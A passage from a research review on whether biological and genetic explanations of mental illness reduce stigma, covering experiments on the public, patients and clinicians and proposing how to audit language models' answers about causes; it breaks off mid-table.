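Evidence from ordinary familiarity with mental illness is weaker because familiarity is not randomly assigned. More tolerant people, for example, may be more likely to hear about a friend's illness. Elliott and Ragsdale found less stigma among people who had been ill themselves or knew someone who had. In the experiments by Thibodeau and colleagues, people with a history of depression scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower on stigma than others, while the causal explanations had no detectable effect.

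Corrigan and Nieweglowski proposed in 2019 that stigma falls as people become more familiar with mental illness but rises again in very close relationships, where the illness can be a heavy burden. Gibson, Lindsay and Szeto (2025), in *Mental Illness Stigma and Microaggressions*, tested parts of this theory in an experiment that examined both the quality and the closeness of relationships. Contact with a cheerful colleague may reduce stigma, even if contact with an exhausting brother increases it.

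In *Effects of Promotion and Compunction Interventions on Real Intergroup Interactions*, 62 female students in Britain worked on a task with someone they believed had a history of schizophrenia. Beforehand, the researchers falsely told a random half of them that a test had shown they were highly prejudiced against people with mental illness. Being told this harmed the interaction. Campaigns that mainly make people feel guilty could therefore make them more awkward with the people the campaign is supposed to help.

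### Is one paragraph a fair test of a campaign?

These experiments measure how people answer questions, usually within minutes of reading or hearing a particular message. Stricker and colleagues' participants typically finished the whole study in just over seven minutes. That is too soon to know whether a belief will last until the next day, or long enough to affect how someone responds when a person with a mental illness wants to rent the house next door.

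The experiments probably underestimate the effect of a campaign in some ways. Campaigns repeat their message for years, through doctors, schools, advertisements and friends, and people may change their behaviour because they see others changing. Participants may also believe the explanation before the experiment starts. By 2006 most Americans already thought a chemical imbalance was a likely cause of depression, so a control group that reads no explanation still has one in mind. If campaigns have already persuaded most people, an experiment that adds another paragraph about the brain may find no effect, however large the original effect was.

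Sometimes the explanation people read doesn't change what they believe. Thijssen and colleagues describe an experiment by Siddiqui and Rutherford in which 252 people read either that scientists had found the genetic basis of addiction or that scientists had shown it had none. The two groups ended up with similar beliefs about whether addiction is genetic, so their similar levels of stigma are little evidence of how genetic beliefs affect stigma.

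In other ways, the experiments may overestimate a campaign's effect. Participants have few distractions, and Stricker and colleagues kept the article on the screen for at least a minute, which is longer than most people look at a poster. An experimental text also tends to give one cause without qualification, while someone who sees a campaign may also read a news story that says something different.

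Another weakness of these experiments is their reliance on self-reports. *When Do Psychosocial Explanations of Psychiatric Problems Increase Stigma?* describes an experiment in which 103 students heard about a man who had schizophrenia with a biological cause, schizophrenia with a psychosocial cause, or diabetes. The students attributed more stigmatising views to other people than to themselves. They may have been right, or they may have been describing attitudes of their own that they didn't want to admit. If one explanation makes people more embarrassed to express prejudice, their questionnaire answers could improve while their behaviour stays the same.

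A closer test of a campaign would randomly assign whole towns to receive it or not, wait several months and then measure behaviour, such as whether landlords reply to someone who mentions a stay in a psychiatric hospital. This would be expensive because it would need many towns. But campaigners can't learn from another online experiment with the same questions whether a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, measured just after people read a paragraph, would grow with years of repetition or disappear by the next day.

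## Studies of patients, families and clinicians

In nearly all the studies described so far, people judged someone else. Patients who are told that a chemical imbalance caused their illness have to apply that explanation to themselves, and it may change how their relatives and doctors see them. If patients respond as the public does, a biological explanation should make them blame themselves less and expect less recovery. In the best-known experiment, it lowered expectations of recovery but did not reduce self-blame. In interviews, however, many patients say that a medical explanation relieved them of blame.

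### A false test for a chemical imbalance

For *Effects of a chemical imbalance causal explanation on individuals' perceptions*, Kemp, Lickel and Deacon (2014) recruited students with current or past depression and gave them a sham "Rapid Depression Test". According to *Hopeless Excuses*, an essay that quotes the procedure, an assistant in a lab coat swabbed the inside of each student's cheek, took the sample away and came back ten minutes later with a bar chart. For one randomly chosen group, the chart showed very low serotonin and normal levels of other brain chemicals, and the assistant said that this imbalance had caused their depression. The other students' charts showed normal levels of everything, and the assistant told them that an imbalance was not the cause.

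| Outcome | Students who heard they had an imbalance, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Self-blame | No difference |
| Expected recovery | More pessimistic |
| Confidence in managing low mood | Lower |
| View of treatment | Rated drugs as more credible and effective than psychotherapy; the others expected about the same from both |

*What's wrong with believing in the chemical imbalance theory of depression?* (2014), a blog post about the experiment, reports that the false result made students more likely to attribute their depression to a chemical imbalance, so disbelief can't explain the finding on self-blame. The post calls the evidence on managing mood weaker than the evidence on expected recovery.

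As in the experiments on addiction, ruling out a biological cause may have increased blame in the comparison group. The experiment therefore had a better chance of finding a difference in blame than if the comparison group had been told nothing about the cause, but it found none. The result for recovery is harder to interpret, because a normal test result may have made the comparison group more hopeful.

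*Where do “chemical imbalance” beliefs come from?* points out that psychotherapy and medication work about equally well for most cases of depression, so someone who dismisses psychotherapy because of a false belief about serotonin may miss a treatment that would have helped.

Zimmermann and Papa later tested written explanations on depressed adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Mad in America's *Explaining Depression Biologically Increases Prognostic Pessimism* reports that a biological explanation made antidepressants seem more credible but didn't appear to reduce stigma. Unlike Kemp and colleagues' false test, the explanation didn't change how participants saw psychotherapy.

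In *Are Causal Beliefs Associated With Stigma?*, Carter, Read and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 60 people with psychosis to learn about either biogenetic or psychosocial causes. Self-stigma fell in both groups, but only the psychosocial explanation reduced external stigma, the kind directed at people with psychosis in general. Because both groups received an explanation, the fall in self-stigma could have come from an hour of friendly attention or from answering the same questions twice. If the explanations did reduce self-stigma, it seems to have mattered little which type of cause they gave.

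Describing depression as a malfunction may do more harm than attributing it to a chemical. PsyPost's *Reimagining depression as an alarm bell rather than a broken brain* describes an experiment in which 279 adults read that a fictional patient, Alex, had low serotonin. Some read that her brain was malfunctioning, and others that serotonin is supposed to drop when a person's needs are not being met. The second group thought Alex had more control over her recovery and rated her depression as less severe. However, the participants were judging a stranger. Both versions also assume that a blood test can reveal low serotonin as the source of depression, which the research doesn't support.

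### Results of genetic tests

Other researchers have given people false genetic results. In *Blue Genes?* (2018), people with depressive symptoms took a sham test for a genetic risk of depression. *Genetic testing for susceptibility to major depressive disorder* (Kaya, Savitskaya and Bloom, 2025), a review of such research, reports that those told they had the predisposition felt less able to manage future negative emotions than those told they did not. A short video about how the effects of genes can change made them more hopeful. In another study in the review, a similar video still had detectable benefits six weeks later.

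The video did not stop people from reporting more depressive symptoms after hearing that they were genetically predisposed to depression. In a further experiment that Kaya and colleagues describe, these people averaged 13.9 on a questionnaire about their symptoms over the previous two weeks, compared with 11.1 among people who heard that they weren't predisposed. A false test result can't have changed the two weeks before it, so it must have changed what people remembered or were willing to report. Bad news in general doesn't explain the difference, because people who heard that they had a genetic risk of high blood pressure reported fewer depressive symptoms than those who heard that they were predisposed to depression. Doctors diagnose depression largely by asking about recent symptoms, so a real genetic result could lead them to overdiagnose it.

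*Effects of genetic information on memory for severity of depressive symptoms* (Ahn, Bitran and Lebowitz, 2020) found a similar bias in memories of someone else. Participants read about a depressed person and then about another person with more severe symptoms. If they had learned that the first person was genetically predisposed to depression, they were more likely to mistakenly attribute the second person's symptoms to the first. *Impacts of Learning One's Own Genetic Susceptibility to Mental Disorders*, a review by Ahn and Perricone, attributes such effects to the essentialist misconception that genes are unchangeable and define who a person is.

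Not every sham test has changed people's beliefs. In a preregistered trial published in 2023, researchers told 49 people with current or past depression that they did or didn't have a genetic predisposition to it. The test result changed neither their beliefs about depression nor the electrical brain activity that the researchers recorded. With about 25 people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

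A false genetic result can also worry healthy people. In *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses*, Vogel, Barthel and colleagues (2026) gave 76 healthy adults a false genetic report before a stressful task that included a speech and mental arithmetic. Those told that they were highly susceptible to stress were more concerned and restless than the others, but their heart rate, blood pressure and stress hormone responses did not differ significantly.

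Studies of real genetic test results are more reassuring. Kaya and colleagues describe one in which researchers offered people their result for the serotonin transporter gene. About two-thirds asked for it, 92% of those who received it were pleased to know, and none regretted it. But people with the version then thought to be riskiest reported more distress than others, and still did three months later. The largest studies have since found no link between this gene and depression, so the result that distressed them probably had almost no bearing on their risk.

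Companies now sell polygenic scores to the public. *Viewing direct-to-consumer genetic test results for depression risk is psychologically well tolerated* (Berns, Dhamija and colleagues, 2025) followed customers of the testing company 23andMe whose scores put them at higher risk, comparing 361 who looked at their result with 556 who did not. On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, the change in symptoms was 0.17 points better among those who looked. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.59 points better to 0.24 points worse, which suggests that any harm to the average customer was small.

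Customers chose whether to look at their results, so this wasn't an experiment, and those who expected to be upset may have avoided looking. The researchers measured symptoms of depression and anxiety, which are different from self-stigma or beliefs about recovery. 23andMe's *Does Knowing You Have a Genetic Risk for Depression* (2025) attributes the study to scientists at the 23andMe Research Institute, the non-profit that now runs the testing service and so has an interest in showing that its tests are safe.

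The sham experiments and the 23andMe study may both be right. Experimenters who tell people they have a predisposition and question them the same day measure a first reaction, which could fade. A score that reports somewhat higher odds may also worry people less than a statement that their genes predispose them to depression. To find out, researchers would have to give real scores to randomly chosen people and follow them for months.

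Some randomised trials on alcohol have given participants their real genetic test results. *Study protocol of brief intervention using gene polymorphism information for excessive drinking* summarises two that tested *ALDH2*, a gene for an enzyme that helps the body break down alcohol. In the first, of 200 American students, those with a low-activity version of the gene drank less 30 days after learning about it. In the second, of 329 male employees, learning the result made no significant difference to how often they drank, but men who learned that their enzyme worked normally tended to drink more.

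A favourable genetic test result may encourage risky behaviour. In one survey that Kaya and colleagues cite, 57.5% of people said that a low-risk result for depression would make them think they were resilient to it, whatever stress they faced. An unfavourable result can be useful even if upsetting. *Considerations for the application of polygenic scores to clinical care* describes a study in which people who imagined having a high genetic risk of alcohol use disorder felt more distressed, but also said they would be more likely to drink less and talk to a health care provider.

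### Patients' own beliefs

Surveys can cover beliefs that patients have held for years, but they can't show what effects those beliefs have. Many patients don't favour biological explanations. *Beliefs About the Causes of Psychosis Among Persons With Psychosis* includes a survey of 311 patients in England, who rated possible causes from 1 to 5. Psychosocial causes averaged 3.37, biogenetic causes 3.13 and spiritual causes 2.30. In a smaller Indian survey in the same review, about 60% of patients combined different kinds of explanation.

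*Do biogenetic causal beliefs reduce mental illness stigma* (Larkings and Brown, 2018) reviewed 15 studies of patients and mental health professionals. Ten linked biogenetic beliefs with more stigma or more negative attitudes, and only two linked them with less. Like the 2011 review of population surveys, this count does not account for the size of the studies. It also combines people's views of themselves with professionals' views of their patients. Still, the review offers little evidence that patients who adopt a biological explanation will feel less stigma.

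Spiritual explanations may also be associated with self-stigma. In *Facility based cross-sectional study of self stigma among people with mental illness*, a survey at a hospital in southwest Ethiopia, patients who believed more strongly in supernatural causes had somewhat higher self-stigma (a standardised coefficient of 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect correlation if this belief were the only factor). So did patients who had used traditional treatment. Together, the factors in the analysis explained only 18% of the variation in self-stigma, so beliefs about causes can explain at most a small part of why some patients think badly of themselves.

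Beliefs about causes are also linked to what patients expect from treatment. Kaya and colleagues cite a study of people seeking hospital treatment for depression. Among those with more severe symptoms, the ones who believed more strongly in biogenetic causes expected less from treatment and found it less credible. This fits the experiments on pessimism, but the low expectations could come first. Someone whose depression has persisted through several treatments has good reason to expect little from the next one, and may conclude that the cause must be biological.

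Interviews show how a belief about serotonin can affect a patient's choice of treatment. In *Recovery from recurrent depression with mindfulness-based cognitive therapy and antidepressants*, some patients compared their need for antidepressants with a diabetic's need for insulin. One of them, Annie, began taking the drugs because her doctor said that she had less serotonin than other people. Another patient couldn't see how mindfulness would counteract depression "if it's generated by a chemical imbalance". The belief had not stopped these patients from joining a study of mindfulness.

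### Relief and feeling defective

Patients often describe a medical explanation as a relief. In interviews that Kaya and colleagues review, people with depression said they had felt ashamed of not being productive enough. After a doctor explained the biology of depression, they blamed themselves less and no longer thought their own inadequacy had caused it. Depressed patients in Danish genetic studies said seeing their illness as genetic made it legitimate and eased their guilt. Some also felt taking part gave their suffering a purpose, because the research might help later generations.

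The same information discouraged other patients. Some of the Danish participants came to see depression as unpreventable, and some said that a genetic test would destroy any hope of improving their lives. The comparison with diabetes can also either reassure or discourage patients, because it implies that needing medication is no disgrace but also that their bodies lack something and always will.

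People may also feel relieved when a doctor rejects the biological explanation. In a comment on the 2014 blog post, a US psychiatrist writes that patients are almost always grateful to hear that they do not have a chemical imbalance, because this gives them hope. One doctor's impression is weak evidence, and patients may be reluctant to disagree with a psychiatrist. But patients may value having a doctor take their problem seriously and explain it, whatever the explanation.

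Interviews and experiments may disagree about self-blame because the patients in the interviews usually heard the chemical imbalance explanation from a doctor, along with a diagnosis and treatment, any of which could have made them feel less guilty. Kemp and colleagues' students received only a chart from a stranger. Many of them may also have heard about serotonin years earlier, when it could still have changed how they saw themselves. The experiment is better evidence of the explanation's own effect, while the interviews are closer to what happens in a doctor's office. Neither shows that patients need to hear about a chemical imbalance to stop blaming themselves.

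### Parents and other relatives

A genetic explanation should help parents who fear they raised their child badly. Some of the Danish patients said their families had become more accepting of depression and that it was easier to talk to relatives and ask them for help.

However, few relatives seemed to need that reassurance in *Illness perceptions, depression and anxiety in informal carers*, a survey of about 94 people looking after someone with depression. Only 3.2% thought their own behaviour was a cause, while 26.8% cited family problems and 75.2% cited the patient's behaviour. Carers aren't necessarily parents, and people may not want to admit to a researcher that they feel responsible.

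Many of these carers believed in biological causes but still held the patient partly responsible. About 61% cited heredity and 55% a chemical imbalance, and at least a third must have thought that both heredity and the patient's behaviour were causes. A family can accept that a relative's depression is inherited and still think that the person should try harder.

Believing that a mental illness is inherited can also worry parents. A father who no longer thinks he caused his child's illness by being too strict may now think he passed it on. According to attribution theory, he has no reason to feel guilty, since nobody chooses which genes a child inherits. But he did choose to have children, and he may have known that depression ran in his family. None of the studies here measured this kind of guilt in parents, so they don't show whether it outweighs the relief.

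The evidence about decisions to have children is better. *Cluster randomized controlled trial of a psycho-educational intervention* cites research on families with several cases of depression or bipolar disorder, in which worry about genetic risk contributed strongly to a reluctance to have children. Patients and families often greatly overestimated the risk to close relatives. Telling them only that the illness is genetic could make this worse, while telling them the actual size of the risk might reassure them. Education can improve understanding of such risks. In *Evaluating the impact of a new educational tool*, a randomised trial with 325 students, those who read an explanation of polygenic scores for alcohol use disorder understood the scores better than those who did not.

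### Clinicians' empathy

*Effects of biological explanations for mental disorders on clinicians' empathy* (Lebowitz and Ahn, 2014) tested whether the explanation given for a patient's disorder affects how clinicians feel towards the patient. In three online studies, American psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and other mental health clinicians each read four descriptions of patients, two with a biological explanation and two with a psychosocial one. They rated how well words such as "warm" and "compassionate" described their feelings towards each patient.

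Empathy was lower after the biological explanation in all three studies. The last column below gives the shares implied by the published statistics if the differences in clinicians' ratings follow a bell curve. If the type of explanation had no effect, the share would be 50%.

| Clinicians | Conditions | Explanations compared | Estimated share with less empathy after the biological one |
|---|---|---|---|
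| 132 | Schizophrenia, social phobia | Biological or psychosocial | 70% |
| 105 | Depression, obsessive–compulsive disorder | Biological or psychosocial | 66% |
| 106 | Depression, social phobia | Mostly biological or mostly psychosocial | 62% |

In the first two studies, the difference appeared among medical doctors as well as other clinicians. Clinicians in all three studies also expected psychotherapy to work less well when the explanation was biological or mostly biological. They expected medication to work better, except for schizophrenia.

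Like other experiments that compare only two kinds of explanation, these studies cannot show whether the biological explanations lowered empathy or the psychosocial ones raised it. In the third study, the psychosocial explanations included events such as childhood trauma and bereavement, which make most people feel sorry for the person affected. Lebowitz and Ahn did not include a group of clinicians who read no explanation, because that group would have known less about the patients. Giving the group an equally long passage of neutral background would have solved that problem. They did check that the psychosocial explanations were not more upsetting to read. Only 13% to 17% of the clinicians they contacted took part, and the studies did not measure blame.

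A later experiment supports this doubt. In *Implications of genetic attributions for addiction among addiction professionals*, Lebowitz, Rattenni and Sorge (2024) asked 385 professionals about Charlie, a patient with a drinking or gambling disorder whose genetic test showed either that he was predisposed to it or that he was not. Learning that he was predisposed made the professionals more likely to see his problem as genetic, but it didn't significantly change their empathy, blame, desire for social distance or expectations of recovery. The comparison group read no story about a difficult life that could have made them feel especially sorry for Charlie.

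Other differences could also explain the result. The Recovery Research Institute's *Stigma and addiction* suggests that addiction professionals may have views that are hard to change, and those in the study had treated patients for 17 years on average. They also saw only one version of Charlie, while Lebowitz and Ahn's clinicians could compare explanations directly.

Professionals who themselves saw Charlie's problem as more genetic blamed him less and had more faith in medication, but they were more pessimistic about his recovery and had less faith in psychotherapy. Randomly assigning the genetic explanation in the experiment did not produce this mixed-blessings pattern. Professional training could explain some of the association, since professionals with a medical background saw the problem as more genetic and more permanent, and also blamed him less and felt less empathy.

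Predictions of illness can also have mixed effects. Buchman, Imahori and colleagues (2023), in *The Influence of Using Novel Predictive Technologies on Judgments of Stigma*, asked 310 North American health professionals about Jane, a 22-year-old worried about developing schizophrenia or alcohol use disorder. A brain scan, a machine-learning app on her phone or a psychosocial assessment predicts that she will develop the condition. Professionals held Jane less responsible after the scan or the app than after the assessment. The scan also increased pity, while the app reduced anger but increased fear.

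The app analyses Jane's messages, movements and sleep, so it isn't a biological explanation. It may have made her seem less in control because a machine could apparently predict her illness. That would fit the theory that people fear loss of control more than a fixed defect. The psychosocial comparison was also less moving than those in Lebowitz and Ahn's studies, as it mentioned only that Jane had an older father and grew up in a big city.

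Surveys of professionals mostly link biological explanations to more stigma. Valery, Prouteau and colleagues (2022), in *Part of the solution yet part of the problem*, found that biological beliefs were among the main factors associated with stigma in 357 French mental health professionals. *How do education and experience with mental illness interact with causal beliefs* cites a study in which professionals mostly gave biological causes for schizophrenia, while patients and relatives named psychosocial stress. The professionals also saw patients as more of a risk. But they may have met more patients in crisis, which could affect their views of both cause and danger.

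Patients tend to believe clinicians' explanations, so these explanations matter beyond clinicians' own attitudes. *Where do “chemical imbalance” beliefs come from?*, a 2025 survey of 1,219 students, found that healthcare providers were the only source of the chemical imbalance explanation that predicted belief in it, after controlling for the other sources.

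## Testing language models with fixed questions about causes

Some people now ask a chatbot, instead of a doctor, why they are depressed. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of American adults who used language models and had a mental health diagnosis. Almost half had used a model for mental health support. Researchers can examine how models explain mental illness by giving them the General Social Survey's vignettes and questions. So far, researchers have used these mainly to measure stigma and have published very little about the models' answers on causes.

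### The survey questions put to GPT-4o and Llama

To find out whether language models could safely replace therapists, Moore and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and four versions of Meta's Llama. Each model first received a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, meant to give it the best possible chance of doing well. The prompt described the model as an expert therapist, summarised good practice from ten professional guidelines and manuals, and included an instruction not to stigmatise clients.

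The researchers then gave the models the vignettes about schizophrenia, depression, alcohol dependence and daily troubles. Each vignette had 18 versions, covering every combination of two genders, three ethnicities and three levels of education, which made 72 in all. They asked each question separately so that no answer could affect the next. The model had to choose one of four graded answers or "Do not know". They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, so each model gave its most probable answer.

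An answer counted as stigmatising if it expressed unwillingness to have some kind of contact with the person or rated violence towards others as likely. GPT-4o gave such answers 38% of the time, and the largest Llama 75%. For alcohol dependence, the figures were 43% and 79%. All the models except the smallest Llama gave significantly more stigmatising answers about alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than about depression. None of the models gave stigmatising answers about daily troubles. The largest Llama did worse than a version about a sixth of its size, so larger models were not reliably better.

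All five models always answered that they were unwilling to have the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family. At temperature zero, a model gives its most probable answer every time, even if that answer is only slightly more probable than the others. A result of 100% therefore means that the model favoured unwillingness whatever the person's gender, ethnicity and education, but gives little indication of how strongly. The oldest model's results are even weaker evidence, because with the therapist prompt it gave a usable answer to only 198 of 1,008 questions.

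Prompting a model to act as an "expert therapist" might also make it refuse contact for reasons unrelated to stigma. For example, it might decline to spend an evening with a client because therapists are not supposed to befriend their clients. This probably explains little of the result, because all but one of the models gave at least as many stigmatising answers without that prompt.

A language model has no neighbours, colleagues or family, so its answer about living next door to someone matters only if it is related to how the model treats users. In a separate test, Moore and colleagues gave the models messages from imaginary clients with delusions, suicidal thoughts or other symptoms. GPT-4o had given about half as many stigmatising survey answers as the largest Llama, but it replied inappropriately about as often. The survey answers were evidently a poor guide to how the models would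 treat a client.

Questions about causes largely avoid this difficulty because they concern the person in the vignette, not the respondent's own life. A model can be right or wrong about whether schizophrenia is partly inherited. Moore and colleagues asked about causes, but they used the answers mostly to check that the models could identify a mental health problem in the vignettes. They show these answers only as bars in an appendix figure, so the paper gives no percentage for how often GPT-4o attributed alcohol dependence to bad character.

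The paper is also unclear about which questions the models answered. It reports 14 questions, which matches the 1,008 prompts each model received for 72 vignettes, but the published list has only 13. Seven of these are about causes or recognition and six are about stigma. The list omits the survey's item on stressful circumstances, although stress is one of the best-supported causes of depression. If the models weren't asked about it, the results can't show whether they would endorse it as a cause.

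Moore and colleagues' comparison with the public also needs checking. They write that Americans in 2018 showed less stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression and daily troubles. This is hard to reconcile with the American trend papers, which found that even in 2006, before attitudes to depression improved, people were less willing to work with someone who had schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than with someone who had depression. A coding mistake, such as reversing the scale for some questions, could explain the discrepancy. Moore and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o was about as stigmatising as the public towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia, but that conclusion is not reliable until someone recalculates the human figures.

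### Newer models and other languages

In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), Sankar, Nafar and colleagues at BetterHelp, an online therapy company, put the same questions to eight other models, including Claude Opus 4.5. The more capable Claude models gave fewer stigmatising final answers. Asking a model to reason before answering also reduced stigmatising answers, but the reasoning often contained stigma that the answers did not. The researchers also asked about causes, but didn't score those answers because they thought a multiple-choice answer to such a question could not prove or disprove stigma. Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, is the newest model in any of these tests of attitudes, so none of the percentages here describes the models of late 2026.

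A model's answers can change with the language of the question. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen3-32B several stigma questionnaires in English and Chinese. They translated the questions by hand, then translated them back into English to check the meaning. The American vignettes came with questions about contact and violence, scored from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more stigma. On these, GPT-4o averaged 2.61 in English and 2.92 in Chinese, and Qwen3 averaged 2.91 in English and 3.12 in Chinese.

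Most of the other questionnaires gave the same result, but Qwen3's answers to one that asks how the public treats former patients did not differ between languages. Language also affected a practical task, identifying stigmatising conversations. GPT-4o found 47% of them in English and 43% in Chinese, while Qwen3 found 55% and 44%.

Xu and Hu did not use the survey's cause items. Their closest measure was a depression questionnaire that includes the statement "Depression is a sign of personal weakness". On the part about the respondent's own views, scored from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6, GPT-4o's answers averaged 1.33 in English and 1.55 in Chinese, indicating firm disagreement with such statements. Qwen3's answers averaged 2.00 and 2.44, indicating weaker disagreement.

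Xu and Hu suggest that the models learned different social attitudes from English and Chinese text. Small differences in tone between the translations could also contribute. The published significance tests probably make the differences in the models' answers look more certain than they are. Xu and Hu asked each question 100 times, but at temperature zero a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so 100 repetitions provide little more information than one. When they also ran the questionnaires at a higher temperature, most of the differences remained, but GPT-4o's small difference on a general mental illness scale disappeared.

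### Measuring something other than the chosen answer

*Bias in Large Language Models for Mental Health*, a preprint, tested nine models with ten social questions about vignettes that varied in symptoms and severity. The researchers treated the difference between a model's written answer and a human expert's as the degree of bias. This difference varied with the combination of symptom and severity.

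One of the preprint's measures, ROUGE-L, scores how many words two texts share in the same order. This is a poor measure of stigma. Suppose the expert writes "I would be happy to work with her" and the model writes "I would not be happy to work with her". The two sentences score 0.94 out of 1, although they have opposite meanings. "Yes, gladly" would score 0, although it agrees with the expert. The preprint also used a measure that compares meanings, which should do better, but a model can still differ from an expert without being prejudiced.

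Attribution theory implies that the perceived cause of a condition should affect how people treat those who have it. Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2025) tested a similar idea in language models in *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models*. They asked three small models for advice in 37 social situations, such as whether to hire a candidate from a stigmatised group. People in an earlier study had rated the same groups on six features, including origin (whether someone is born with the attribute, acquires it by accident or brings it on deliberately) and peril (how much of a threat the group seems to pose).

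Groups that people rated as more dangerous received more biased advice (a correlation of 0.65), but origin was not a significant predictor. This resembles the human surveys in which perceived danger predicted social distance better than blame did. Origin may still matter, because the groups rated most dangerous, such as people with a criminal record, also tend to be blamed for their situation. In an analysis that includes both features, some of the effect of blame may appear as an effect of danger. The 93 groups also range from older people to gang members, so the result might not hold for different explanations of a single illness.

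None of these tests covers prognostic pessimism, one of the main drawbacks of biological explanations. The best-known evidence on it is out of date. In *Comparing the Perspectives of Generative AI, Mental Health Experts*, Elyoseph and Levkovich (2024) gave four chatbots from August 2023 a vignette about a 24-year-old with symptoms of schizophrenia. They ran each chatbot 20 times and compared the answers with Australian surveys of professionals and the public. ChatGPT-3.5 was more pessimistic than every human group about recovery with treatment. The researchers concluded that GPT-4, Claude and Bard agreed with the professionals.

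GPT-4 and psychiatrists agreed only on average. With the six possible outcomes numbered from 1 (full recovery) to 6 (getting worse), GPT-4 averaged 2.75 and psychiatrists about 2.9. But GPT-4's answer was "partial recovery" 75% of the time, while 6% of psychiatrists chose it. About 92% of psychiatrists expected the problems to recur after a full or partial recovery, compared with 25% of GPT-4's answers. GPT-4's answers were therefore less optimistic than those of many psychiatrists about how far people recover, but more optimistic about whether they stay well.

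### Choosing vignettes and questions for an audit

An audit systematically tests a model's outputs against a stated standard. To audit a model's causal explanations, researchers could start with the four American vignettes, including the daily troubles control.

The survey's text and many of its results are available online, so a model may have learned them in training. Adding a second, unpublished description of each condition would show whether the model answers differently when the wording is unfamiliar, and would make it harder for developers to train for the audit. Moore and colleagues avoid calling their test a benchmark, partly because being a good therapist involves much more than doing well on such a test.

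Clinicians should confirm that each new description fits its diagnosis. Sankar and colleagues' vignette for bipolar disorder describes a man who has become quieter, sleeps more and has lost interest in yoga, with no sign of mania. A model that says these changes are part of the normal ups and downs of life is not clearly wrong.

The 13 questions that Moore and colleagues list are a good base, but an audit needs four more. Researchers should restore the stress item, ask separately about self-harm, and measure blame and pessimism directly by asking whether the person is responsible for the problem and how likely recovery is.

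### Varying the person, the language and the wording

The 18 combinations of gender, ethnicity and education let researchers check whether a model blames some people more than others. Sankar and colleagues found that race and gender did not affect the stigma results, so they tested only a random selection of the combinations. An audit of causes should use all 18, because a model could give the same answer about working with a Black man and a White man who drink too much, yet attribute only one man's drinking to bad character.

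The moral and spiritual items need particular care in translation. In Chinese, for example, "God's will" could become the will of the Christian God or the will of Heaven, and a model might reasonably rate the two differently. Back-translation might miss this difference because both phrases could be translated back into English as "God's will". Researchers should include both versions.

Researchers should also reword each question and reverse the order of the answers, in case the model tends to choose whichever comes first. Gueorguieva and Caliskan found that wording alone can change the amount of bias. The models they tested gave significantly different results when the user expressed doubt about what to do than when the user expressed a positive intention, such as wanting to help as many patients as possible. Researchers who use only one wording could mistake the effect of that wording for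 a fixed attitude.

Suppose the researchers use two descriptions of each of four conditions, 18 identities, 17 questions, two languages, three wordings and two answer orders. Each model then receives 29,376 different prompts (4 × 2 × 18 × 17 × 2 × 3 × 2). Asking each one five times, at the temperature ordinary users get, would produce 146,880 answers. These are short and cheap to collect, but they concern only eight descriptions of behaviour. The margin of error should reflect how much the results vary between descriptions and wordings, because dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 146,880 would make almost any difference look certain.

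The researchers should run every test both with and without a therapist prompt, and record the exact version of the model. Moore and colleagues name one version of GPT-4o in their text and an earlier one in their tables, so anyone repeating the test would have to guess which version they used.

### Coding the answers

Most answers will be one of the four ratings, but some will be "Do not know", a refusal or a comment that fits no category. How researchers count these other answers can determine the result. In the next table, which uses invented figures, a model has answered 100 questions about whether alcohol dependence comes from the person's own bad character. It rated this likely 20 times and unlikely 30 times, and answered "Do not know" 50 times.

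| Treatment of "Do not know" | Share of answers that endorse bad character |
|---|---|
| Counted as not endorsing | 20% |
| Left out | 40% |
| Counted as endorsing | 70% |

Sankar and colleagues counted "Do not know" as non-stigmatising. Gueorguieva and Caliskan removed "can't tell" from the instructions and counted anything other than a clear yes or no as unbiased. Under either rule, a model that never gave a definite answer would get a perfect score. The two American trend papers also use opposite rules, so an auditor who compares a model with the wrong paper could find a difference that doesn't exist.

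No single rule for handling "Do not know" answers suits every question. "Do not know" is a sensible response to the bad character item, because the vignettes contain almost no information about anyone's character, but it is a weak response to the question about genes and schizophrenia, where the evidence is strong. The best solution is to publish the share of "Do not know" answers for each item and the results under all three treatments. Refusals need a separate count. When a model refused a few questions, Sankar and colleagues repeated them at a slightly higher temperature and got valid answers. But if a model usually refuses to say whether a patient has a bad character, those refusals are also a finding.

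Researchers may want to use another model to classify comments that fit no category, but that model needs written rules. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.5, to find stigma in 470 news and Reddit texts, of which experts had judged 87 stigmatising. With only a basic instruction, GPT-5.5 found 75 of the 87 but also flagged 192 of the other 383. Explicit rules for hard cases, such as texts that merely discuss stigma, reduced this over-flagging. The experts often disagreed at first about whether a text was stigmatising, so an audit also needs people to check a sample of the classifications.

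### Comparing a model with the public

Researchers should calculate the human percentages from the original data, separately for each vignette and with the same rule for "don't know" answers. As a rough guide, 41% of Americans in 2018 thought bad character was a likely cause across all the vignettes.

Even a careful comparison of percentages can mislead, because the human figure is a share of people and the model's is a share of prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 60% chance of rating bad character "somewhat likely" and a 40% chance of rating it "not very likely". At temperature zero it will choose "somewhat likely" every time, so its figure will be 100% and it will appear more than twice as moralistic as the public. If researchers sample its answers in proportion to these chances, the figure will be about 60%, or one and a half times the public's. They should report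 the sampled figure, or the chances themselves if the developer makes them available.

Matching the public's answers is also not a sensible goal for a model. In 2006, most Americans thought bad character was a likely cause of alcohol dependence, and a chatbot that repeated this view to people struggling with alcohol could harm them. Comparing a model's explanations with the public's helps show where the model is unusual, but whether its explanations are right has to be judged against research on causes.

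### What should count as a failure

The table lists proposed scores for the answers that can be scored from the evidence or the design of the vignette. "Likely" covers both "very likely" and "somewhat likely", as in the American papers.

| Condition | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
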